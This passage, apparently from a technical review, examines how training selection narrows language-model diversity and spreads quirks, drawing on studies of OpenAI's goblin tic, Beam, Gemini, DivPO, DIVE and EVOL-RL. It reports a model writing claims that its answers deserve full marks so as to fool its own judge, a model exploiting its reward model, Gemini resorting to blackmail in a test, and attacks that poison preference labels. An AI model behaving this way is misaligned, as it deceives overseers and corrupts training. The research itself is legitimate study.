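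If a model overrates all its own answers equally, the bias has no effect when those answers are compared with each other. Suppose the model adds one point to everything it wrote. Both answers in a preference pair get the point, so their difference stays the same. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which also removes the point. In such comparisons, the bias matters only if it is larger for some answers than others, for example the ones most typical of the model's style. Selection would then resemble the confidence-based selection that made Sumit and colleagues' models lose extra entropy. A uniform bias would also matter in loops that compare the current model's answers with an older model's, as Wang and colleagues' remedy does.

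Zhong's toy experiment shows how a model can exploit its own judgement. Training rewarded the rating only for being a valid number, so it did not directly encourage generous ratings. But in one run, the model wrote in its answers that they deserved full marks, and the judge read these claims along with the rest of the answer. If such a claim raises the rating, it spreads through the model's answers like any other quirk that does so.

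The Price equation can help show whether a model's self-score is rising because its answers are better or because it has become a more lenient judge. The trait is the score, and because the judge changes, the transmission term is no longer zero. Suppose the old model gave its own answers an average of 3.5 out of five, and the new model gives its new answers 4.2. The developers have the old model score the new answers, and the average is 3.7. Selection accounts for 0.2 of the rise, and the change in the judge accounts for the other 0.5. Even the 0.2 is an improvement only by the old judge's flawed standards.

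None of these experiments compared a fixed judge, a retrained judge and a self-scoring judge on the same model with a known quirk. Wang and colleagues came closest when they repeated self-rewarding training with a separate, fixed judge, but they compared win rates, which can also favor longer answers.

### When some of the judges are hostile

People who pick answers can have preferences that conflict with those of other users, or can set out to do damage. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, extend the model of Ferbach and colleagues, in which users pick the training data, to this case. A fraction φ of the users are malicious and choose by a reward r̃ in place of the genuine reward r. When each user sees many items, one round multiplies an item's probability by

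$$
\omega = (1-\phi)\, \frac{e^{r}}{\mathbb{E}[e^{r}]} + \phi\, \frac{e^{\tilde r}}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\tilde r}]}
$$

With e^r as the trait, the Price equation gives the change in what genuine users get:

$$
\Delta\, \mathbb{E}[e^{r}] = (1-\phi)\, \frac{\text{Var}(e^{r})}{\mathbb{E}[e^{r}]} + \phi\, \frac{\text{Cov}(e^{r}, e^{\tilde r})}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\tilde r}]}
$$

The first term is never negative. The sign of the second depends on whether malicious users tend to pick what genuine users like. Wei and Zhang prove bounds with the same structure for any number of items per choice. If the covariance is positive or zero, the average of e^r cannot fall, however many users are malicious. If it is negative, this guarantee no longer holds, and the average may oscillate or stay below its maximum.

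A negative covariance does not always do harm. Suppose there are only two answers, and that genuine users weight the good one three to one while malicious users weight the bad one three to one. The good answer still takes over completely if at most a quarter of the users are malicious. If a third are malicious, the good answer settles at 83 per cent and the bad one at 17 per cent. Disagreement among users preserves some variety that unanimous users would eliminate, although here the variety consists of bad answers.

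The formula also covers a reward model with an unintentional flaw, if φ is taken as the share of choices that depend on a quirk. If the quirk is unrelated to quality, the covariance is zero, and quality still improves but more slowly. Wei and Zhang designed attacks that instead aim to make the covariance as negative as possible by flipping a limited number of preference labels, while keeping the corrupted reward close to the genuine one. These attacks disrupted training on both synthetic and real datasets.

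Mixing original data into each round prevents any item from disappearing, but Wei and Zhang show that it does not guarantee improvement. When the covariance is negative, their lower bound on the average of e^r is below the average for the original data, so the model could end up worse than it would without selection.

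## What production models show

Companies rarely train a second copy of a production model without the step they suspect of causing a problem. Their reports cover full-scale systems but lack a control model trained on randomly selected answers, which would separate the effect of selection from the effects of the rest of the training.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one quirk through several versions of ChatGPT. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins and asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The increase did not seem alarming until GPT-5.4, which mentioned the creatures much more often.

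ChatGPT's mentions of "goblin" were concentrated in answers to users who had chosen a personality called "Nerdy", whose instructions asked for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of these mentions, so the average Nerdy response mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the average of other responses.

The instructions explain part of this, since a model told to be playful is more likely to use odd metaphors. To check whether training also contributed, OpenAI compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2 per cent of the audited datasets, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs with these words higher. This figure is a share of datasets, not of answers, and OpenAI did not publish how much higher the scores were.

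The audit comes close to measuring the selection term of the Price equation, which is the covariance between a trait and reward. If a share p of answers has the trait, this covariance is p(1 − p) times the difference in average reward between answers with and without it. OpenAI checked whether that difference was positive or negative. A positive difference makes the trait spread, but slowly at first if p is tiny, so a quirk like this is easy to miss early on.

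The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but OpenAI found that mentions of the creature words rose over training by nearly the same proportion without those instructions as with them. The model uses the same weights in both settings, which could explain this. If training triples the odds of a rare word in one setting and the change carries over fully, the word also becomes about three times as common elsewhere, from a lower starting point.

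OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward favours playful answers, some of which mention creatures. The model then mentions creatures more often, and some of its outputs become data for later supervised fine-tuning. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also verbal tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

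OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of creatures in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. It also filtered creature words out of the training data and removed the reward that favoured them. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding agent, to suppress these mentions.

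The audit and the timing are good evidence that the reward started or strengthened the habit, but they don't show how much of GPT-5.5's increase came from the reward and how much from recycled text. To separate the two, OpenAI would have needed to train one copy without the Nerdy reward and another with the reward but without creatures in the recycled text, and it reports neither. It also didn't measure whether answers became less varied overall. Because the training combined reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, the case is limited evidence about repeated DPO on best-versus-worst pairs.

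### Forecasting a behaviour from its starting frequency

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar case in Beam, the company's first open-weight model. Some training tasks required the model to ask a simulated user for missing information, and the model began to ask unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations. Reflection added two graders that penalised such questions and other ways of gaming the reward, which made the unnecessary questions less frequent.

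Reflection also tried to predict such changes before they happened. It borrowed from population genetics the idea that a trait's future depends on how common it is and how much advantage it has. For a behaviour that appears in a share p of sampled answers, the report gives

$$
\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p}{1-p} \approx 2\kappa\eta\, g\, p(1-p)
$$

where g is the behaviour's reward advantage, in standard deviations within a group of answers to the same prompt. The constant κη measures how fast the training recipe changes the model. Reflection measured p and g from a few dozen scored groups before reinforcement learning began. It fitted κη on one completed run and reused the value for the others.

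Reflection calls this a replicator-type equation. In the replicator equation, a constant advantage raises a behaviour's log-odds at a constant rate. Reflection's equation has an extra factor of p(1 − p), which comes from ordinary gradient ascent with two options and makes rare behaviours spread much more slowly. Under Reflection's equation, a behaviour that starts at 1 per cent takes about eight times as long to reach half of all answers as one that starts at 10 per cent, compared with about twice as long under the replicator equation.

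The same reasoning gives a forecast for the reward R:

$$
\frac{dR}{dt} = \kappa\eta\,\sigma_R
$$

Here σ_R is the standard deviation of reward within a group of answers to the same prompt. The reward rises as long as those answers differ in score, and it levels off at the pass@k ceiling, roughly the best the starting model can do in k attempts.

Across 318 post-training runs, the equation's predictions for the separate components of the reward correlated with the actual gains at r = 0.79. The report's baseline for comparison, the pass@k ceiling alone, correlated with the gains at r = 0.46. The equation therefore accounts for about 62 per cent of the variation in gains (r²), and the ceiling alone for about 21 per cent.

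This is better evidence for selection than the slowing gains in the self-rewarding experiments, because the forecasts used measurements taken before training and a constant from a single run. But it comes from one company's recipe, and many of the 318 runs were probably variants of one another, so they are weaker evidence than 318 independent tests would be.

Forecasts for specific behaviours are less well supported. Reflection reports that the equation correctly predicted whether a misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions, but gives no correlation for these forecasts. It used the forecasts to choose filters and reward changes that would suppress template-heavy answers and needless formatting.

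Beam's training for helpfulness also shows overoptimisation in a large model. Under the first recipe, scores on Reflection's own conversation test peaked early and then collapsed as the model exploited its reward model. Under the second, scores levelled off early. The final recipe used stronger judges, fixed the known exploits and penalised length. Every two weeks throughout, people rated answers from the latest checkpoints, and Reflection used their ratings to recalibrate the scorer.

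This time scores rose throughout training. The automated test predicted that Beam would beat GLM-5.2, another open model, in 56.5 per cent of comparisons, and human raters preferred Beam in 56.3 per cent, so by that measure the model had not drifted far from what people wanted. The recipes differed in several ways, so the improvement can't be credited to fresh labels alone.

For early checkpoints, human ratings of overall quality depended most on whether an answer covered everything the user had asked, but for later ones, coverage counted for less and staying focused counted for more. Selection could cause this shift, because once nearly all answers cover the request, coverage no longer separates good answers from bad ones. A scorer fitted to the early ratings would keep rewarding longer, more complete answers even after coverage had become less important to people.

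### Traits that survive filtering

In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied how much the last stages of training matter by giving two Gemini models supervised fine-tuning after pretraining, with no reinforcement learning. The models' results were very close to those of the production models on tests of refusals, cheating at programming tasks and choices in ethical dilemmas. The team had not expected this and does not claim that it holds for other companies' models.

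Reflection, by contrast, found that the frequency of a behaviour can change dramatically during reinforcement learning. Its equation suggests that both findings could be true, because a behaviour that the reward neither favours nor penalises stays at its starting frequency. But Google DeepMind did not measure how much the reward favoured or penalised the behaviours it tested.

Supervised fine-tuning on an older model's answers can also pass on traits that the older model gained through selection during reinforcement learning. Developers try to prevent this by removing examples that show an unwanted trait. In a June 2026 post, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and others on the Google DeepMind team found that this filtering often works surprisingly badly.

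Researchers studied three traits of Gemini 3 Flash: expressing distress when told repeatedly that it was wrong, doubting that the year was 2026, and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test. To find the source of these traits, they trained the pretrained model on 10,000 prompts from the fine-tuning data of Olmo 3 and varied which model had written the answers.

Blackmail and doubts about the date persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, but not when the team used Olmo's original answers, which came from other companies' models. The prompts were the same in both cases, so the two traits must have come from the answers. Distress, by contrast, fell when the prompts changed and hardly depended on which model wrote the answers.

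The team then picked out the prompts that seemed most relevant. For the date, they chose the 734 prompts where either model's answer mentioned a date, and for blackmail, the 540 where either answer involved role-play.

| Answers to the relevant prompts | Answers to the other prompts | Did the trait appear? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Gemini | Yes |
| Olmo data | Gemini | No |
| Gemini | Olmo data | Yes |
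| None; prompts dropped | Gemini | Yes, almost as much |

A few hundred answers were enough to produce each trait. Replacing those answers removed the trait, but deleting them had almost no effect. Deleting an example reduces the training towards a trait without adding any against it. The remaining Gemini answers may still produce the trait, either because they contain milder versions that no filter catches or because they imply a general character that includes it, but the team could not tell which.

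The result is relevant to OpenAI's repairs, which included filtering out creature words. Filtering may work better on these words than on a tendency to doubt the date because they are much easier to find, and removing the reward may help further. OpenAI gives no figures for a model trained entirely after the repairs.

A more controlled experiment gives another reason to distrust filters. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) instructed a model to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase unrelated text. Training a second model on the paraphrases increased that model's preference for the animal by up to 19 percentage points, even though aggressive filtering had removed paraphrases that changed the meaning. The effect persisted even when the text explicitly contradicted the preference.

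This is an example of subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher's trait from data unrelated to that trait. Google DeepMind's team says it happens between models with the same initial weights. Their teacher and student had different initial weights, so they count their result as evidence against subliminal learning as the cause of Gemini's traits. In a self-training loop, though, each model learns from a recent version of itself, so the effect should be most likely there.

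### How alike released models' answers are

Audits of released models compare them, usually without access to their training. The best known is *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which collected 26,000 open-ended requests from real users and tested more than 70 models on 100 of them. Each model answered each request 50 times. In 79 per cent of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average embedding similarity above 0.8.

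Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82 for the pairs shown. Two models from Alibaba's Qwen family wrote an identical motto for a self-help page. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from competing companies, used several of the same phrases in an advertisement for phone cases.

A score of 0.8 is hard to interpret without knowing how similar answers to the same request normally are. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the original comparison was with answers to unrelated requests, which are bound to differ. They instead looked at pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, and between 20 and 32 per cent of these pairs still scored above 0.8.

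Some of the apparent sameness therefore comes from answering the same question, but not all of it, because the pairs from the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs. Neither study collected human answers to the same requests, so the studies don't show whether the models' answers are less varied than those of a crowd of people.

Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the study's main example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues had described two clusters of answers, a larger one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which it is a weaver. In 750 new answers from 15 models, 80.5 per cent used a river. Only 13.6 per cent used a weaver, fewer than used a sculptor or a pickpocket, and dozens of rarer images appeared, including a candle and a glacier. Some answers used several images. In the original study's data, 90.2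 per cent of answers used a river and only 3.3 per cent used weaving.

The rare metaphors came largely from five models that listed several in an answer. Among the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, the effective number of different metaphors, calculated from Shannon entropy, was only 1.86. Time was among the least varied of the twelve topics tested, so it makes the models look more uniform than most topics would.

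The similarity between companies' models points to a common cause rather than drift. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data or training on text written by other models, but they leave the cause open. Scorers that favor similar answers would also make the models similar.

Their study gives one reason to suspect that the scorers contribute to the loss of diversity. They collected 25 human judgements for each of a set of answers and found that reward models and language-model judges matched people less well where people disagreed with each other. Many open-ended requests have several good answers that appeal to different people. A scorer that ranks those answers anyway creates selection pressure towards a preference that people as a group don't have.

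### Do raters simply prefer typical text?

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, blame the human ratings themselves. In their account, people like familiar text, so a reward model fitted to their choices favours whatever the model was already likely to write. They express the reward as

$$
r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)
$$

where r_true is the real quality of answer y and α is the strength of the preference for typical text. Putting this into the optimum for reward with a KL penalty gives

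$$
\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{\,r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}
$$

An exponent above 1 makes common answers more common. When answers are equally good, even a weak preference for familiar ones determines which is chosen.

*Verbalized Sampling* estimates α from 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had judged equally correct. The answer with the higher probability under a base model tended to win on overall helpfulness, with an α of 0.57 or 0.65 depending on the base model. A one-standard-deviation increase in the difference in probability multiplied the odds of winning by 1.42 to 1.47. But equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, and a base model may give clear writing a higher probability, so part of this preference could be for real quality.

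In the paper's second test, five base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the other answer in 52 to 62 per cent of pairs from four datasets. This is weaker evidence, because the preferred answers may have been better. GPT-4 supplied the labels in one dataset, so the tendency isn't purely human.

The fitted α also has to be divided by the answer's length before it goes into the formula, because it applies to the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For an answer of n tokens, the exponent becomes 1 + α/(nβ). With α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, the exponent is 1.57 for a ten-token answer but only 1.03 for a 200-token one. By this calculation, a single round would noticeably narrow the choice of a bakery name but barely affect the phrasing of a long essay.

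Repeated selection makes the effect larger. If each new model becomes the next reference and the scorer stays the same, the exponent for ten-token answers is 6.7 after ten rounds. If the starting model gives one name twice as often as another that is equally good, the model gives the first name about three times as often after one round and about 100 times as often after ten. Typicality bias is therefore better understood as a claim about what the scorer selects for than as an alternative explanation to selection.

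A preference for typical text doesn't explain every quirk. It predicts that the outputs the starting model already produces most often will dominate. Goblins are not typical of helpful answers, and they spread because one particular reward favoured them. Other flaws in a scorer can thus make something rare become common.

Zhang and colleagues also propose a remedy that requires no training. The user asks for five answers with their probabilities instead of one answer. In creative writing this raised diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. Asking for several answers without probabilities gave about 60 to 90 per cent of that gain, depending on the task. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found that the probabilities added little. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o reached 92.8 per cent coverage when asked only for all the answers and 87.2 per cent when also asked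 for probabilities. A small Llama model reached 92.4 per cent without probabilities and 93.8 per cent with them.

The prompt's success is therefore poor evidence for typicality bias in particular. But it shows that the trained model can still produce many alternatives that it rarely gives in response to a plain request. Schaeffer and colleagues also raised diversity by changing the prompt.

Olmo 3's developers released the model at each stage of training, which makes it possible to compare the explanations. Karouzos and colleagues found that the version that answers directly lost most of its diversity during DPO, as either explanation would predict. The version that reasons before answering lost most of its diversity earlier, during supervised fine-tuning. Human raters' preferences can't have directly caused the loss at that stage, although they may have shaped the models that wrote the example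 answers.

A third version, RL-Zero, went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. It kept a median of 94 per cent of the base model's diversity across tasks, and at least 71 per cent on every task. Its training involved selection throughout, so selection alone need not remove much diversity. But in the direct-answer version, reinforcement learning on school mathematics removed 37 per cent of the base model's diversity, probably because an automatic check on the final answer favoured the most common correct method. That could explain the loss without any preference for familiar text.

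The versions of Olmo 3 also differ in their prompts and amount of training, so comparing them doesn't show how much each cause contributes. A direct test would be to estimate the typicality term, subtract it from the reward, and run several rounds with and without this correction from the same starting model. Any loss of variety that remained with the correction would have to come from something else, such as other preferences of the scorer, the training method or drift.

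## Experiments that change how answers are selected

If selection makes a model's answers more alike, changing the selection rule should change how alike they become. Several groups have changed the rule, usually to find a better training method. Their results show that selection can control diversity, but they are weaker evidence that selection caused the loss, because a rule that rewards rare answers would also restore variety lost to drift or truncated sampling.

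### Favouring rare answers

In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin and colleagues kept the DPO loss and changed only the pairs. Their method, DivPO, has one setting, ρ, and three steps:

1. The model writes many answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores them.
2. Answers within ρ per cent of the top of the score range go into an upper pool, and those within ρ per cent of the bottom go into a lower pool.
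3. The rarest answer in the upper pool becomes the chosen one, and the most common answer in the lower pool becomes the rejected one.

With ρ at zero, DivPO is the same as ordinary best-versus-worst pairing. The bakery scores run from 0.7 to 2.1, so a ρ of 50 per cent divides them at 1.4. Suppose the model gives "The Golden Loaf" more often than "The Golden Crust", and "Crumb" more often than "Ovenbird". Ordinary pairing chooses "The Golden Loaf" and rejects "Ovenbird", while DivPO chooses "The Golden Crust" and rejects "Crumb". At a ρ of 30 per cent, "Ovenbird" is the only name in the lower pool, so DivPO rejects it however rare it is.

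The closest counterpart in evolutionary computation is fitness sharing, in which similar individuals split their fitness:

$$
f'_i = \frac{f_i}{\sum_j s(d_{ij})}
$$

Here d_ij is the distance between individuals i and j, and s falls from 1 for identical individuals to 0 beyond some set distance. If the two golden names count as identical and the others as unrelated, the golden names' scores fall to 1.05 and 0.95, and "Crumb" becomes the best with its unchanged score of 1.2. A type loses its advantage as it becomes common, so several types can survive together. Dividing scores only makes sense if they have a natural zero, which a reward model's scores lack. DivPO avoids this problem by treating all scores near the top as equal and selecting among those answers by rarity.

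Lanchantin and colleagues first asked Llama 3.1 8B to invent a person's first name, city of birth and occupation in a strict format. Valid outputs scored 1 and all others 0. Ordinary DPO paired valid outputs with invalid ones, while DivPO mostly paired rare valid outputs with common valid ones. The table covers 10,000 outputs from each model, with rarity measured by word frequency.

| Training | Valid outputs | Different values as a share of valid outputs | Different values, approximate number |
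|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 24.1% | 1,100 |
| DPO, offline | 99.3% | 20.4% | 2,030 |
| DivPO, offline | 98.7% | 45.0% | 4,440 |
| DPO, online | 99.99% | 8.5% | 850 |
| DivPO, online | 99.8% | 54.1% | 5,400 |

The last two columns are averages over names, cities and occupations. The last one is calculated from the other two, and is included because the published percentages make the untrained model look too varied by comparison. Longer lists contain more repeats, and the trained models produced more than twice as many valid outputs. Offline DPO may not have reduced variety at all, but online DPO clearly did, since it gave fewer different values in 9,999 valid outputs than the untrained model gave in 4,551.

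The loss of diversity under online DPO is odd, because its pairs didn't favour any name over another. Common names may have spread through drift or through the extra updates that common answers receive, or some names may have spread because they happened to appear in correctly formatted answers. Selecting for rarity more than offset the loss. Online DivPO gave over six times as many different values as online DPO, and a separate reward model scored the outputs about the same.

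Users who ask for random characters want a wider range of names, but stories are a harder test because an unusual word can be a bad choice. Lanchantin and colleagues had the model list five words for a story with a given title, sampling 100 answers for each of 5,000 training titles. With ρ at 30 per cent, DivPO's answers contained 74.6 per cent more different words than DPO's and scored 6.4 per cent lower. For the title "The Eyes of the World", sixteen DPO answers used 31 different words, with "witness" in eleven of them. DivPO's answers had the same average score and used 58 different words, including "prophecy" and "mirage" but also "ennui" and "amulet".

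Lanchantin and colleagues also tested two simpler ways to get more variety, raising DPO's β and raising the untrained model's sampling temperature. At any given reward score, DivPO's answers were at least as varied as those from either method. This suggests that DivPO's extra variety was more than added randomness, at least as measured by the reward model.

Much of the gain disappeared in full stories. The untrained Llama wrote a paragraph from each list of five words, so the training affected only the lists.

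| Source of the word lists | Different words in the stories | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 766 | 0.1609 |
| DPO | 708 | 0.1638 |
| DivPO, ρ = 10% | 737 | 0.1625 |
| DivPO, ρ = 20% | 784 | 0.1603 |
| DivPO, ρ = 30% | 814 | 0.1600 |
| DivPO, ρ = 50% | 921 | 0.1528 |

At a ρ of 30 per cent, the advantage over DPO shrank from 74.6 per cent to 15 per cent. No setting beat the untrained model on both quality and variety, so DivPO is better described as letting users choose a trade-off between the two than as removing it. It needs little computation beyond generating the 100 samples per prompt, because the model's own probabilities can be used to measure rarity. Asking a much larger language model to pick the most and least unusual answers worked worse. It raised the number of different words in the lists by only 2 per cent over the untrained model, compared with 35 per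 cent when answers were picked by probability.

### Keeping old answers and choosing varied ones

*DIVE* tracked diversity over six rounds of DPO on Mistral 7B, using the model from each round as the reference model for the next, whereas DivPO's experiments didn't track diversity from round to round. The model wrote 10 or 50 solutions to each training problem, and a program marked them by comparing their final answers with the known ones. The ordinary loop made at most five pairs per problem, each with one right and one wrong solution.

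The paper's method adds the solutions from all earlier rounds to the pool and picks solutions for training that differ from one another. It first discards extreme outliers, measured by embedding distance, because choosing for variety alone picked bad solutions and hurt accuracy. It then starts with a random solution and repeatedly adds the one that most increases the variety of the set.

Novelty search, introduced by Lehman and Stanley, similarly selects individuals that are far from their neighbours and from an archive of earlier individuals, regardless of how good they are. A robot in a maze, for example, gets credit for reaching a new place, even one further from the exit. The maze's walls limit where the robot can go, but a language model can produce new text just by writing nonsense, so it needs a separate check on quality.

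These are the results on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems. The diversity columns cover correct solutions only.

| Loop | Distinct n-grams | Embedding distance | Pass@1 | Pass@50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 10 solutions per problem | 0.345 | 0.111 | 70.4% | 97.6% |
| Ordinary, 50 solutions | 0.309 | 0.106 | 71.8% | 97.5% |
| 50 solutions, old ones kept | 0.348 | 0.118 | 71.6% | 97.4% |
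| 50 solutions, chosen for variety | 0.440 | 0.145 | 71.6% | 97.6% |
| 50 solutions, both changes | 0.448 | 0.152 | 72.2% | 97.2% |

Choosing for variety accounted for most of the improvement. Keeping old solutions helped less, and with 10 solutions per problem it didn't help consistently. But it required fewer samples. Generating 10 new solutions a round and keeping the old ones took 60 samples per problem over six rounds, while growing the pool to the same size with fresh samples took 210 and produced less variety. This makes sense if the model's output has already become less varied, because extra samples then mostly repeat existing solutions, while the old solutions date from before the loss. Ferbach and colleagues' theorem about mixing in original data relies on the same effect.

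Diversity rose on all eleven measures that *DIVE* reports, including the number of different sequences of equations, so the solutions differed in more than wording. It is less clear that the extra variety helped the model solve more problems. A model that keeps more ways of solving a problem should solve more problems when it has fifty attempts at each, which is what pass@50 measures. On GSM8K there was hardly any room for improvement, and the results on MATH, a set of harder competition problems, were mixed. With 10 solutions per problem, the two changes together raised pass@50 from 58.0 to 61.0 per cent, but keeping old solutions produced the same gain on its own, without making the answers more varied. With 50 solutions per problem, pass@50 was lower with both changes (58.6 per cent) than in the ordinary loop (60.6 per cent).

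### More answers per problem

Comparing the two ordinary loops comes close to testing whether larger tournaments cause faster collapse. Diversity fell in both, and fell further with 50 solutions per problem than with 10. On MATH, the distinct n-gram score was 0.612 with 50 solutions and 0.647 with 10.

The selection explanation predicts this direction, but probably not for this experiment. Solutions were marked only right or wrong, as in the loops of Wu and colleagues, so more samples gave more pairs but not more extreme ones. If the model gets a problem right nine times out of ten, ten solutions contain one wrong one on average, enough for one pair. Fifty contain about five, enough for four pairs on average under the limit of five. The loop with 50 solutions therefore trained more, especially on problems the model could already solve.

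Diversity fell most on those problems. Over the rounds, variety among correct solutions fell by 43.8 per cent on problems the model got right at least 80 per cent of the time, and by 19.7 per cent on problems it got right less than 20 per cent of the time. Selecting for correctness removes few solutions to an easy problem, since nearly all of them pass, and it doesn't distinguish between correct ones. The extra pairs could explain the larger loss, and so could the sampling, which used a temperature of 0.7 and excluded unlikely tokens. The result is better evidence about the effect of the amount of training than about the effect of tournament size.

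### Majority votes and novelty

When nobody knows the right answers, training can reward a model for agreeing with its own majority answer. The existing method TTRL samples 64 answers to a question, treats the most common final answer as correct and rewards the answers that match it. This is the reverse of fitness sharing, because it rewards answers for being common. If 40 per cent of the samples give the same wrong answer and 35 per cent give the right one, training makes the wrong answer more common and widens its lead in the next vote.

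Zhou and colleagues coined the term "selection-induced diversity collapse" for this loop. They used TTRL to train the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Base on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. The model's pass@16 on those problems fell from 32.4 per cent before training to 16.7 per cent afterwards. Its pass@1 after training was also 16.7 per cent, which means it solved five problems on every attempt and never solved the other 25.

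Their own method, EVOL-RL, keeps the majority vote and adds a reward for novelty. Each answer's reasoning gets a novelty score:

$$
u = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\bar{s} + m\right)
$$

Here s̄ is the answer's average similarity to the others on its side of the vote, and m is its similarity to the closest of all the sampled answers. The scores are then rescaled to run from 0 to 1 within each side. Depending on its novelty, a majority answer earns between 0.5 and 1 and a minority answer between −1 and −0.5, so a minority answer always earns less than a majority one, however novel it is.

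EVOL-RL compares an answer's novelty only with that of answers on the same side of the majority vote. This resembles niching, in which competition stays mainly within groups so that one successful type can't displace all the others. EVOL-RL is only partly a niching method, because majority answers always rank above minority answers.

EVOL-RL also changes how training uses the rewards. It adds an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for staying uncertain about the next token, and raises GRPO's limit on how much one update can increase a token's probability, so that rare, high-scoring answers can spread faster. Zhou and colleagues tested these changes separately, so the effect of changing the selection rule can be compared with the effect of changing the update. The table gives pass@1 and pass@16 on AIME 2025, which wasn't in the training data. The untrained model scored 5.5 and 30.0 per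 cent.

| Method | Trained on 500 MATH problems | Trained on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote only (TTRL) | 7.2% / 29.9% | 4.6% / 18.5% |
| Novelty reward added | 12.5% / 37.4% | 9.2% / 32.2% |
| Entropy bonus and higher limit added | 11.1% / 34.8% | 15.9% / 37.4% |
| All three added | 16.1% / 41.9% | 17.1% / 42.0% |

The novelty reward alone prevented the collapse, so the selection rule matters. But the entropy bonus and the higher limit also prevented it without changing the majority vote, and on the smaller training set they helped more than the novelty reward did. A harmful selection rule may do little damage if the update is gentle enough. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because one problem on AIME 2025 is worth 3.3 points. When the model trained on the MATH problems, combining the novelty reward with the entropy bonus but not the higher limit did worse than using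 the novelty reward alone.

Both methods lost entropy and wrote shorter answers early in training, but only EVOL-RL recovered. The standardisation in GRPO may be part of the reason. Once all the sampled answers agree, TTRL gives them the same reward, so the advantages are zero and training stops. Under EVOL-RL the rewards still range from 0.5 to 1, and dividing by their standard deviation produces advantages of the usual size, which favour the most unusual reasoning. The advantages are just as large when the answers are near-copies, so the method could also reward trivial differences.

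In one of several checks, Zhou and colleagues took the MATH problems where the majority answer was wrong and counted how often at least one minority answer was right. Between steps 40 and 105 of training, this share fell from 45.1 to 38.3 per cent under TTRL and rose from 45.3 to 55.5 per cent under EVOL-RL. Random text would rarely contain a correct minority answer, so the rise is good evidence of useful variety.

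They also used a larger model to judge whether pairs of correct solutions took different mathematical approaches. The share of pairs with different approaches rose from 11.1 per cent before training on AIME 2024 to 22.2 per cent after it. The comparison used 25 and 51 pairs and didn't include TTRL. In a separate check of which solutions shared an approach, the judgements of another developer's language model matched the embedding measure in 84 per cent of cases.

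Some of EVOL-RL's gain in pass@16 may come from longer answers, since longer reasoning can solve more problems even without more variety. Over the same 65 steps, the average answer grew from 593 to 1,983 tokens under EVOL-RL and shrank slightly under TTRL. Longer answers also slow training, probably by more than the novelty calculation does, which remained a small part of each step.

The gains don't depend on majority voting. When Zhou and colleagues used known answers in place of the vote, the same three additions raised pass@16 by 9.0 points on AIME 2025 and by 12.7 on AIME 2024. They give a theoretical reason for this. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and training maximises

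$$
J_\lambda(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}[d(y,y')]
$$

where d is the difference between two answers drawn independently. With λ at zero, a model that always gives the same right answer does as well as one that gives many. Now suppose there are two right methods, with shares w and 1 − w and a difference of D between them. The second term is 2λw(1 − w)D, which is largest when the shares are equal. Moving a small share ε of the probability to wrong answers costs ε in reward and can add at most about 2λεD_max in variety, where D_max is the largest possible difference. If λ is below 1/(2D_max), wrong answers are never worth it. The result assumes that training knows which answers are right, which a majority vote can't guarantee.

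### Labels that express doubt

Other methods keep the usual pairs but treat the labels as less certain. This is more relevant to flaws in the scorer than to diversity. Softer labels also ensure that the DPO loss has a minimum, which it doesn't have with hard labels.

In self-rewarding training, one sign of an unreliable label is that the model changes its mind. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, used this as follows. The model writes five answers to each prompt. Both it and its predecessor rank them by how much more probable each answer has become since the original model. The consistency rate C is the share of pairs of answers that the two models put in the same order, averaged over all prompts. The new model then trains on the best and worst answers with weight C on the usual label and 1 − C on the reversed one. The loss for a pair is smallest when

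$$
h = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{C}{1-C}
$$

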